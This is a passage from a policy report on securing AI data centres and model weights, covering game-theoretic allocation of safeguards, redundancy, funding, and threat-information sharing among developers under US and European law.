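| P and Q | 25 | 18 | 24 | 25 |

Protecting Q and R achieves nothing against this attacker, who will attack P instead. The owner should protect P and Q, which cuts the worst expected loss from 30 to 25.

The benefit of a set of safeguards is also no longer the sum of their individual benefits. A safeguard at only P or only Q doesn't help, because the attacker can target the other site. Once both sites have one, a third safeguard at R adds no benefit because P is still the best target. The owner therefore has to compare combinations of safeguards instead of ranking safeguards one by one.

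Suppose the owner doesn't know whether the attacker will choose carefully or strike at random. Protecting Q and R gives an expected loss of 30 against a careful attacker and about 18.7 against a random one. Protecting P and Q gives 25 and about 22.3. Protecting P and Q is better if there is more than a 42% chance that the attacker is careful. The chance is probably that high for states but may not be for opportunists.

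### The general problem

Let *xᵢ* be the amount spent on site *i*, *pᵢ*(*xᵢ*) the chance that an attack there succeeds, and *dᵢ* the owner's loss if it does. If attacks on each site come at a fixed rate *tᵢ*, an owner with budget *B* should

minimise Σ *tᵢdᵢpᵢ*(*xᵢ*), with Σ *xᵢ* ≤ *B*

When the owner can divide spending freely among sites and each extra dollar at a site prevents less loss than the one before, the best plan is to divide the money so that the last dollar spent prevents the same loss at every site that gets any.

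If the attacker sees the defences and picks the site where the owner stands to lose most, the owner should instead

minimise maxᵢ *dᵢpᵢ*(*xᵢ*), with Σ *xᵢ* ≤ *B*

The owner spends on the most attractive target until it is no more attractive than the next one, then spends on both, and continues this way until the money runs out. Game theorists call this kind of contest a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits first and the other responds.

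*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) extends the problem to measures that protect every site at once, such as intelligence work. Suppose that for the price of two safeguards, the owner of P, Q and R could vet all staff better and cut an attack's chance of success at every site by a fifth. The expected losses would fall to 24, 24 and 19.2. Against a careful attacker, this beats protecting P and Q because it leaves no unprotected site for the attacker to switch to. Against random attacks, it prevents 16.8 units of expected loss, compared with 28 from protecting Q and R.

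Powell also considers threats that are partly natural. Unlike a spy, a flood doesn't move to Q when P is better protected, so an owner should use the first formula for floods and the second for spies.

### When the attacker wants something else

So far, we have assumed that the attacker wants whatever would hurt the owner most. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) drops this assumption. In its model, the attacker sees the defences and attacks one site, but the owner doesn't know how much the attacker values each target.

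Making one site more secure can increase the owner's expected loss by diverting the attacker to another. Suppose an owner would lose 10 units from a successful attack on a showpiece site and 100 from one on a training site. The attacker values success at 60 for the showpiece and 100 for the training site, with a 60% chance of success at the showpiece and 30% at the training site. The attacker therefore chooses the showpiece, where the expected value is 36 rather than 30, and the owner's expected loss is 6. If a free safeguard cuts the chance of success at the showpiece to 40%, the expected value of attacking it falls to 24. The attacker switches to the training site, and the owner's expected loss rises to 30.

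Bier also finds that an owner should often leave some sites undefended, and that defending a large number of equally valuable sites is hopeless. Suppose the sites are identical, and a safeguard costs 1 unit per site and prevents 20 units of loss if an attack comes. Protecting only some sites sends the attacker to the others, so the owner must protect all of them or none. Protecting all of them saves 20 units however many there are, so with more than 20 sites the safeguards cost more than they save. An owner can therefore protect a few training sites heavily, but may have to accept more risk at hundreds of small deployments.

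The attacker's costs also matter, including the risk of retaliation. Suppose P, Q and R are worth as much to the attacker as to the owner. If an attack costs 26 units, protecting P and Q deters it, because the attacker's expected gain is then at most 25 at any site. If an attack costs 31, the attacker would leave even undefended sites alone, so the safeguards prevent no attacks. This is why a rise in the attacker's costs can make spending on defence either more or less worthwhile, as Bier finds.

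In this model the owner does better by announcing good defences than by hiding them, since the announcement steers attackers away from the most valuable targets. This supports publishing high security ratings. But Bier gives several exceptions. Secrecy can help if the attacker doesn't know which sites are valuable, because announcing heavy protection would reveal them. Some hackers also prefer well-defended targets for the challenge. And secrecy helps when there are too few guards to cover every target, as with air marshals on flights.

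### Patrols in the port of Boston

An owner can also move some safeguards, such as a response team, between sites. Suppose the owner of P, Q and R has only one team, which protects the site it is at as well as a fixed safeguard would. If the team stays at one site, the attacker can still find a target worth 30. If it spends 71% of its days at P and 29% at Q, in random order, the attacker's best target is worth about 26.5. This works only if the attacker can't see where the team is on the day of the attack.

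Security forces have used the same idea. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* traces it to 2007, when researchers began randomising police checkpoints on the six roads into Los Angeles airport. A later system, described in *PROTECT*, has scheduled US Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011.

The Boston system allows for attackers who make mistakes. If *Uᵢ* is what an attacker expects to gain from target *i*, the probability of an attack there is

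e^(λ*Uᵢ*) / Σⱼ e^(λ*Uⱼ*)

With λ = 0, the attacker chooses a target at random, and becomes more likely to choose the best one as λ grows. Coast Guard experts suggested a plausible range of 0.5 to 4, and the developers chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result across that range. In simulations, the resulting schedules did better than ones designed for a perfectly rational attacker. But the simulated attackers followed the same formula, so the test couldn't show whether real attackers follow it.

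Records of actual patrols are more informative. Before the change, crews patrolled often on one day of the week and rarely on another, a pattern an attacker could have learned. Afterwards, no day had so few patrols, and crews visited the more valuable areas consistently. A Coast Guard team playing the attacker judged that deterrence had improved, and crews reported more illicit activity, although the Coast Guard had added no boats or staff.

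Crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the schedule. The evidence shows that a security force can use such a model for daily work and that doing so can expose habits planners had missed, but it doesn't show that the system prevented an attack. AI sites could apply the model to guard patrols, surprise inspections and test attacks, but not to fixed safeguards such as walls and isolated networks.

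### Copies of the same weights

Suppose instead that P, Q and R all hold the same model weights, rather than having separate things to lose, and that a theft from any of them would cause a loss of 100 units. Without safeguards, the expected losses are 30, 50 and 60, so a careful thief would target R. An owner with two safeguards should protect Q and R, which cuts the highest expected loss to 30. Protecting P and Q would leave it at 60.

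The owner can reduce the expected loss from theft further, to 25, by deleting the weights from Q and R and putting one safeguard at P. Q and R can then no longer run the model.

Thiergart said in 2025 that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. These copies may be less secure than any in a data centre, so an owner should find and erase them before paying for better data-centre fences.

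For copies that have to remain, the owner can require every machine to prove that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it before it receives the weights. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) describes how hardware can produce this evidence, signed with keys built into the chip. The check does not protect against a dishonest employee at a site that passes.

### Events that disable several sites

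Copies help against interruption only if the sites that hold them don't fail together. Suppose two sites each have a 5% chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If one percentage point of that 5% comes from a shared cause, such as a power station that supplies both sites, the chance that both fail rises to about 1.2%.

Halving every other cause of failure at both sites would cut this only to about 1.0%, while giving the sites separate power supplies would cut it to about 0.2%. Rating each building on its own would not show how much better the second measure is.

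Shared causes are often outside the owner's site. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), most of the water systems that serve major data centre clusters are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with very few IT staff. Hackers linked to the Chinese government spent ten months inside the network of a small Massachusetts utility that supplies electricity and drinking water. A developer might protect its site best by paying for security at the local water utility.

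Missiles and drones can also disable several sites at once, as the Gulf strikes of March 2026 showed. The owner needs sites in different regions to withstand a regional war, but each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target.

### Walls, drones and isolated networks

Published prices for security are scarce. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs $2 billion more for cyber and physical defences at AI data centres by 2030, but its source is a property adviser's general guide to data centre costs, so the figure is at best a rough guess. It is also tiny compared with capital spending by the largest cloud companies, which will pass a trillion dollars by 2027 according to projections cited by Brookings.

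According to Jones, a data centre in a hardened bunker costs about twice as much per square foot as one built above ground, but computing equipment accounts for the large majority of an AI site's capital spending (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If equipment were 80% of the total, doubling the cost of everything else would add 20%. That is still a lot to pay for walls that might not stop the weapon the owner fears. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), former cybercrime prosecutor Brian Levine says a data centre can do little about a bomb from an F-16.

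Cheaper measures can remove easier targets. Bloomberg Government reports that attackers could shut down a site through its cooling, fire-suppression or access control systems, and that some owners are building their own electrical substations. Owners can also stockpile parts. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* warns that China, which makes many of the generators and transformers, would probably delay replacements after an attack. A spare transformer could shorten the outage considerably, though it wouldn't make an attack less likely to succeed.

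Drones are harder to deal with because the law limits what owners can do. In the United States, a private company generally may not shoot down a drone or jam its signals, since federal law protects aircraft from attack and radio communications from interference. Even detecting a drone can be illegal if the equipment intercepts the content of communications. Owners can install cameras and radar, put screens over exposed generators and cooling units, and agree in advance with the authorities on who will respond. These measures may stop a small drone carrying a camera or a light explosive, but not a military one like those that hit the Gulf sites.

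Isolated networks mainly protect against theft and remote sabotage. Their greatest drawback may be lost flexibility. Under the draft SL5 standard, sites that train a model together would have to send large transfers on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but call the idea speculative.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, concludes that building security into a site from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. An owner should therefore compare safeguards for a planned site before its design is finished, even if a site already in use has a worse rating.

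### RAND's secure inference data centre

An owner can also build a site with fewer functions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites used only for *inference* (running finished models), not for training or research.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with *data diodes*, devices whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. Engineers leave out every feature the site doesn't need and use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave as specified. In 2024, RAND thought the missing measures for SL5 might take about five years to develop. It now says developers can build these sites with proven technologies, though it recommends detailed designs and prototypes first.

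*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a similar approach. Comer and Young listed the steps an AI data centre must perform, removed as many as they could, and set limits on the rest. The result is a custom site with fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and very few people on site. Its users would have to accept delays and intermittent service. Comer and Young argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential by comparison.

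The restrictions rule out most commercial uses. A site with fixed software can't easily adopt a new model, and a chatbot with millions of users can't run on intermittent service. RAND recommends its own design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design's stated aims are to keep data secret and unaltered, but an ambulance dispatcher also needs a prompt answer, so emergency services would need to test the design carefully.

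A diode controls which way data flows but not how much. The site has to send answers out, so it still needs a cap on outgoing data to stop someone from smuggling the weights out through that channel.

The inference site is also only one of the places where the weights are stored. If the developer trained the model at an SL3 site and left a copy there, a thief would go to that site instead. The developer gets the full benefit only if it secures or deletes every other copy.

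### Spare capacity

Spare sites can greatly reduce the harm from an interruption, although they don't stop an attacker. The American Security Project says that a fully fault-tolerant data centre needs a duplicate of the whole system, including the AI chips. A duplicate is extremely expensive, and demand for computing already exceeds supply.

Spreading the load over more sites needs less spare equipment. If *n* equal sites have to carry the full load after losing one, their spare capacity must be

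1 / (*n* − 1)

of the load. Two sites need 100% extra, three need 50% and six need 20%. To survive the loss of any two, six sites would need 50%.

In an emergency, a developer could also stop some research and use the research machines to serve customers. It would lose research time but need much less idle hardware. This works only if the machines can run the service and either already hold the weights or can get them quickly. Both arrangements again increase the risk of theft. Staff also need to rehearse the switch, and Bloomberg Government reports that companies have had few real opportunities to do so.

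The owner can save more by deciding in advance which users come first. If a third of the load is work that can wait a week, the spare sites need to carry only the other two thirds.

### Special compute zones

Governments can offer developers something they want in return for better security. In early 2025, the US think tank IFP proposed *special compute zones*, areas where developers could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The federal government would help finance power plants and speed up permits, often on federal land. Developers would have to protect their sites against the most sophisticated attackers. Government agencies would help them design sites, vet staff and run test attacks.

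This could work because developers value speed highly. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. Even doubling the price of electricity would cost less. If a zone got such a site running a year earlier, the developer could spend up to $500 million on security there and still be better off.

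By the same estimate, a security review that delays the site costs over $40 million a month, assuming the cost of delay is spread evenly over the year. A government that wants strong protection should therefore approve designs quickly and train enough inspectors before construction starts.

IFP points to earlier programmes with similar conditions. The 2009 US grants for modernising the power grid required recipients to have cybersecurity plans, and the government can reclaim semiconductor subsidies from companies that break their security commitments. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) advises the Department of Energy to put security first when choosing sites on its land, and to go beyond ordinary commercial standards.

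But a 5-gigawatt zone concentrates computing capacity, so a single attack or power failure could stop much of it. Zones are a good way to pay for protection against theft, but to protect against interruption, the government would have to spread them out and make sure they didn't all depend on the same suppliers.

### Who should pay

A developer will normally pay for a safeguard only if it saves the developer more than it costs. Suppose a theft would cause 100 units of harm, 30 to the developer and 70 to everyone else. A safeguard costs 10 units and cuts the chance of theft from 0.3 to 0.1. It prevents 20 units of expected harm, so it is worth its cost to society, but it saves the developer only 6. The developer won't buy it unless a law requires it or someone else contributes at least 4.

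IAPS and IFP argue that AI companies underinvest in security for this reason. IFP adds that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

In Bier's model, site owners can overspend on some safeguards. If each site has a different owner, one owner's wall diverts the attacker to a neighbour, who then builds a higher wall. The owners end up in a "security race" and spend more in total than a single owner of all the sites would. This is most likely with visible physical defences against an attacker who would accept any of several targets. Underinvestment is more likely when most of the harm falls on outsiders, as with stolen weights. A subsidy for fences could therefore waste money while protection against theft remains underfunded.

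It seems fair for developers and their customers to pay for protecting the developer's property and service. The public has a stronger reason to pay for what no company would buy alone, such as research into tamper-resistant chips. IAPS suggests funding this research through the US defence research agency DARPA, grants to small businesses and prizes. When a safeguard benefits the public but the developer can easily afford it, requiring it by law costs taxpayers less than subsidising it, and stops careless rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping it.

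Insurance can help with losses that money can repair. Bier argues that an insurer, because it covers many sites, has more reason than a single owner to reject measures that merely divert attackers to other sites. But a payout cannot retrieve stolen weights, and an insurer has little reason to prevent harm to people who have no claim against it.

Public money also tends to spread to places that don't need it. After the September 2001 attacks, a formula guaranteed every US state 0.75% of certain federal counterterrorism grants, which divided about 40% of the money equally regardless of risk. A separate programme for the most endangered cities grew from seven cities to 80 in about a year. An official in a rural county in Washington state complained that the county was getting equipment it would never use while Seattle faced the real threat. A fund for AI sites would face the same pressure from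 every region with a data centre. The government could resist this pressure by funding each safeguard according to the loss it prevents and publishing the calculation.

### Does heavy security slow research?

The strongest safeguards, such as the limits on travel and remote work that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, interfere with researchers' work. Researchers may leave for a company with fewer rules, and those who stay may take longer to learn what colleagues have discovered. If a careful developer loses its lead this way, a less careful one may end up with the most capable model.

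Theft can also erase a developer's lead. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead and has a 30% chance this year of a theft that would wipe out the whole lead. Its expected loss is 3.6 months. If strong security cuts the chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to 1.2 months, a saving of 2.4 months. The security is then worthwhile if it slows research by less than 20% for the year. A 10% slowdown would lose 1.2 months, while a 25% slowdown would lose three.

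This counts only the developer's lead. If a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, society might reasonably accept a much larger slowdown.

The developer can also limit the slowdown by applying the strictest rules only to its most dangerous models and most valuable insights, so that most staff can work much as before. Comer and Young report that engineers can reconcile security and usability demands by designing for users' real needs, though they were assessing their own method. A developer could estimate the slowdown by moving one research team to an isolated network for a few months and comparing its progress with that of similar teams outside.

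## Sharing threat information among rival owners

To divide its safeguards well among its sites, an owner needs to know how likely attackers are to strike each one. It can work out how much harm losing a site would do, and it can hire people to test how hard the site is to break into. But its own records cover only the attacks on itself that it noticed, so its estimate of the threat stays incomplete unless other owners share what has happened to them.

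If serious attacks arrive at random, a developer that has gone five years without one could still face an average of up to 0.6 a year, because about one developer in twenty would go five years without an attack at that rate by luck. If five similar developers compare records and none has had a serious attack, they have 25 attack-free years between them, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.12 a year. This assumes that all five attract the same attackers and would have noticed any attack.

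A rival's report can also change an owner's view of its own weaknesses. If thieves got into one site through a management tool, every site that uses the tool should probably get a lower grade until someone has checked it.

CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Anthropic's model into doing 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic found the campaign through its own monitoring, and other developers had no way to learn of it until Anthropic told them. In an earlier case, in May 2000, an information-sharing body for US financial firms learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before government agencies did, but didn't alert them directly. The virus reached an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices.

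### Why rivals hold back

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, reduce the problem to two numbers. Each firm gains *G* from the other's information and loses *L* by disclosing its own. With *G* = 5 and *L* = 3, the results for firms A and B are:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
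| **A withholds** | A gets 5, B gets −3 | Both get 0 |

A and B are each 3 units better off withholding, whatever the other does. So in this *prisoner's dilemma* both withhold and get nothing, although each would prefer that both share.

If all *N* firms share, each gets (*N* − 1)*G* − *L*. Each is then better off than if none shared, as long as *G* is more than *L*/(*N* − 1). With *L* = 3, five developers would gain from a sharing agreement even if each report were worth only 0.8 to each of the others. But any one of them could still avoid losing 3 by withholding its own report, so adding members makes the agreement more valuable without removing the incentive to break it.

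Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that firms hold back even when disclosure costs them nothing. In their model, a firm that receives a partner's security information benefits from part of what the partner spent on security. One of their formulas for the chance of a breach is

1 / ((*x* + 1)(*y* + 1))

where *x* is the firm's own spending and *y* is the share of the partner's spending that it benefits from. If a breach costs 100 units and each firm picks the spending that minimises its own total cost, the formula gives:

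| Situation of the firm | Its spending | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm shares | 9.0 | 10% | 19.0 |
| Both share everything | 3.6 | 4.6% | 8.3 |
| It withholds, partner shares | 2.2 | 3.2% | 5.3 |
| It shares, partner withholds | 9.0 | 10% | 19.0 |

When both firms share, each one's costs fall by more than half. But a firm does even better if it withholds while its partner shares, because the partner, getting no help, has to spend 9 units on its own defences and then hands over the results. Economists call this *free riding*. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms can choose how much to share, they will share nothing. In this example, a firm whose partner withholds pays 19 whether or not it shares, so any cost of disclosure would lead it to withhold too.

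Sharing can also make a firm less secure. When the model uses a different formula, a firm that receives help cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because its savings exceed the increase in its expected losses. The public may not be, since most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on outsiders. A sharing scheme for AI sites should therefore set a minimum level of protection that owners must keep even when they receive help.

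Gordon and colleagues' model leaves out any profit a firm makes from a rival's misfortune, which they admit would be a further reason to keep quiet. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so the model understates their reasons to keep quiet. *Shall we collaborate?* (2016) describes a model that distinguishes the victim's direct loss, its loss of customers to competitors, and the loss to every firm when the whole market shrinks. Rivals have the most reason to help one another when they fear that the market will shrink. A catastrophe caused with one developer's stolen model could well bring strict rules or a collapse of trust for all developers, which makes the case for sharing stronger than it appears in the two-firm table.

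### Making it pay to share

Gordon and colleagues propose that an information-sharing body charge each member for the other members' losses, minus a fixed subsidy. A member that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the losses it could have prevented. But the body would have to verify every loss, and a developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights.

Naghizadeh and Liu instead rely on repeated interaction to sustain sharing. Suppose A and B each share until the other cheats, then stop for good. In the first table, honest sharing earns 2 in every round, while cheating earns 5 once and then nothing. Sharing is the better choice if each firm values the next round at least 60% as much as the present one. If the victim has only a 50% chance of noticing the cheating in each round, the threshold rises to 75%. A developer that expects to win or lose the whole contest within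 two years may not value future rounds that highly.

Noticing that a firm has withheld threat information is the hard part, because nobody can easily check its reports for omissions. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that sufficiently patient firms can still cooperate if an outside assessor publishes imperfect judgements of their reports, or if the firms tell one another whom they suspect. An assessor who already visits a site to rate its security could make these judgements with little extra work, by comparing the site's incident log with what its owner told the other owners.

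### What a company risks

The most obvious risk of sharing is damage to the owner's reputation. Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies in which companies' market value fell after they announced a breach. A developer also depends on customers trusting its models, so it could lose customers over news of an intrusion even if nothing was stolen. This risk applies mainly to reports that name the victim.

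Trade secrets are harder to remove from a report. To explain how thieves reached the model weights, a developer may have to describe its cluster, its tools and where it keeps checkpoints. Competitors can learn that a research team has something worth stealing just from reading that spies targeted it. A report can often avoid these disclosures by describing only what the attacker did, but this makes it less useful to other defenders.

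Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Sharing a list of hostile internet addresses has little to do with prices, but a conversation about how well each company's site is protected could turn to when each will release its next model, and an agreement to hold models back is an agreement about output. AI developers therefore have more reason to be careful than, say, two water utilities.

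**Liability** is a risk because a shared report can be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. Shareholders may sue over a weakness it describes, a regulator may open a case, and sharing a lawyer's analysis of an incident can waive the legal privilege that kept the analysis out of court.

Once a report reaches a US government agency, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, including a journalist, a rival or someone acting for the attacker.

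**Security clearances** limit what governments can share with companies. Governments know the most about state attackers but classify much of that information. A company's security chief with a clearance can read a warning but may be unable to share it with the engineers who would have to act on it, and many AI researchers are foreign nationals who can't normally get a clearance. Officials can remove the sources and write an unclassified version that engineers can use, but the engineers then can't judge how good the evidence is.

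### Whether to publish the ratings

Security ratings are also threat information, and an attacker can use them. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of success at each of four sites and 60% at a fifth. If the thief can't tell them apart and picks one at random, the overall chance of success is 20%. A public list of security levels would let the thief pick the fifth site, raising the chance to 60%. A list of importance scores would create a different risk by showing which site is worth the effort.

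Even if a rating body publishes only a pass mark, when four sites out of five have a certificate, everyone can see which one lacks it. The body could reduce the damage by giving owners a fixed period to repair serious faults before it publishes anything, as researchers commonly do when they find a flaw in software.

But secrecy also protects careless owners. Outsiders could not properly check the risk tiers of US chemical sites, for example, because the tiers were secret. A sensible division would give the full findings to the owner and the regulator, the overall grade to customers and insurers under a confidentiality agreement, and the number of sites at each level to the public. These counts would show whether the industry was improving without revealing how to break into any site. Secrecy is also less useful against the strongest attackers, because a spy agency can scout all five sites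 itself.

### The US law of 2015

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) to remove some of the legal risks of sharing threat information. The law is separate from the agency also called CISA. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that one senator has accused another of conflating the two.

According to CNAS, information that companies share under the law is exempt from public records requests, and the government may not use it against them in regulatory proceedings. Companies that share through designated Department of Homeland Security (DHS) channels are also protected from lawsuits over the sharing. The law protects competitors from antitrust liability when they exchange threat information. Customers can still sue a company over the breach itself if its carelessness exposed their data.

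The law expired on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it on 12 November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, and revived it a few days later, with a new expiry date at the end of September 2026. A further stopgap runs to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill whose Section 1706 would extend the law through 2035, add a definition of AI, and require the government to remain able to share threat indicators in real time. The Senate had not begun floor debate on its own version by early November.

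Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal of the sharing law. He wants an amendment that would bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports talks in early December on another stopgap that would last into late March. Earlier stopgaps extended the sharing law, but there is no guarantee that the next one will.

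Even a long renewal would leave it unclear how far the law covers AI. CNAS points out that the official guidance on the law, which DHS updated in November 2025, doesn't mention AI. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the law's existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI needs, but that new ones would help.

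### Councils, a planned centre and a clearinghouse

For nearly two decades, US officials and infrastructure companies talked in private through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). DHS abolished it in March 2025. Its successor, ANCHOR-CI, dates from July 2026 and has an initial two-year term that DHS can renew. According to Smart Cities Dive, companies and officials can form ANCHOR-CI councils for a sector, an industry that spans several sectors, a region, or problems that cross sectors.

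Accounts of ANCHOR-CI's legal protections conflict. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, says ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections, while Smart Cities Dive reports that the liability protections are gone. Both can be right if FDD means the exemption from the law on open meetings. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* shows that the official notice contains that exemption. Companies can therefore meet in private, but they have less assurance about how regulators or litigants may use what they say. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health industry's information-sharing body, says members had relied on the old protections when they discussed sensitive weaknesses, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the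 Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

ANCHOR-CI could still suit AI sites better than CIPAC did. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* lists data centre operators and cloud companies among those that didn't fit well into the sector councils. An industry council could include them before the government decides whether AI is critical infrastructure, a designation that Johnson reports some groups are seeking. But industries have less independence under ANCHOR-CI. They used to choose their own representatives, and now CISA approves the councils, their leaders and their members, so a developer may speak less freely in front of people it didn't choose.

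An *information sharing and analysis centre* (ISAC) lets firms in one industry exchange threat information. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA said a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. He also said the government did not want to duplicate private groups' work, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The government does not appear to have launched the centre by early December. An unconnected private organisation also uses the name AI-ISAC.

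CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* explains how AI companies can voluntarily report incidents and what the agency may do with the reports. About 150 specialists helped shape it through two emergency exercises.

The newest arrangement, Gold Eagle, comes from President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes it as a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run with industry. AI models now find flaws faster than people can sort them. The clearinghouse checks incoming reports and removes duplicates before passing valid ones to CISA's existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

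When the administration launched Gold Eagle in July, it had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the official promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The programme also relies on the 2015 cyber information-sharing law, and industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) warned that a lapse in the law would put the whole programme at risk.

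Gold Eagle covers only part of the threat information needed to rate sites. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that it handles flaws, while companies report active attacks through other channels. An owner could learn through Gold Eagle that a management tool has a flaw, but not that a foreign intelligence service has spent the year trying to get into similar data centres.

### Arrangements between developers, and in Europe

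Developers can also share threat information with each other without going through government. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. Because the members are few and know each other's systems, warnings can be specific and quick. But developers outside the forum don't receive these warnings, and outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

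European law relies more on mandatory reporting. The NIS2 directive lets companies exchange threat information voluntarily, but it also requires the essential and important entities described earlier to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for AI have five days to report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, to the European Commission's AI Office. A duty to report only partly solves the free-rider problem, because rivals benefit only if the authority shares what it learns. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has long run a confidential platform where organisations of all kinds exchange warnings.

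### Does legal exposure really deter sharing?

CNAS argues that before 2015 companies withheld threat information for fear of antitrust cases, shareholder lawsuits and exposing secrets to competitors, and that the 2015 law changed this. It cites a legislative staffer's estimate that letting the law expire would cut the flow of threat information by perhaps 80 to 90 percent. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a university research group, replies that the legal roadblocks are a myth. US antitrust authorities have maintained for over two decades that properly designed exchanges of technical threat data don't violate antitrust law.

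The Internet Governance Project is probably right on the narrow antitrust point, because sharing a list of hostile addresses is very different from fixing prices. But a policy statement by two agencies doesn't stop a private company from suing. The reply also covers only one of the risks, and doesn't address a firm's fear of its shareholders or its regulator.

The group's second argument concerns Automated Indicator Sharing, the government's flagship programme under the 2015 law, which passes threat data from machine to machine. Participation fell 65% from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 other participants by 2024, and a single private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. The legal protections were in force throughout, so they aren't enough to make firms share, but firms might still share less without them. Operators often ignored the government's feed because it lacked the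 context they needed to act on it, a problem that legal protections can't fix.

The lapses of CISA 2015 have not settled how much sharing depends on the law. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* (2025) advised companies that sharing was still lawful but riskier. A year after the first expiry, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. This conflicts with a forecast of an 80 to 90% drop, cited in a CNAS article he co-wrote, but neither the forecast nor his impression is a measurement. The law was also in force for most of that year, and his organization's members already had agreements with one another.

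The best evidence that exposure matters comes from the end of CIPAC. According to FDD, the oil and gas sector stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored legal protection. Other industry representatives told reporters that their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with officials. These groups were also lobbying for a replacement, which gave them a reason to make the damage visible, and the abrupt closure had damaged their trust in DHS. Still, their behavior changed in the direction CNAS would predict.

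Legal protection probably matters most when owners give frank accounts of their own security failures, and least when they share technical indicators, such as the address an attack came from. Ratings need the frank accounts, because an assessor learns far more from how far the attacker got and which safeguard failed than from an address.

### How well ISACs work

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many attacks ISACs prevent. The favourable evidence is mostly testimony. Industry associations wrote to Congress in March 2025 that the 2015 law had improved their response to large incidents, and CNAS credits the law with the growth of ISACs. The associations' members have a reason to praise the law because it protects them, but they would be unlikely to ask to keep channels they found worthless.

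The unfavourable evidence fits the theory. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013) concludes that the financial industry's ISAC, often held up as a model, had seriously undermined its purpose by failing to get members to share. It proposes building an insurance option into membership, so that members get something besides each other's reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* likewise found no mechanism that rewarded firms for contributing. Both works are old, and the financial ISAC may have changed a good deal since.

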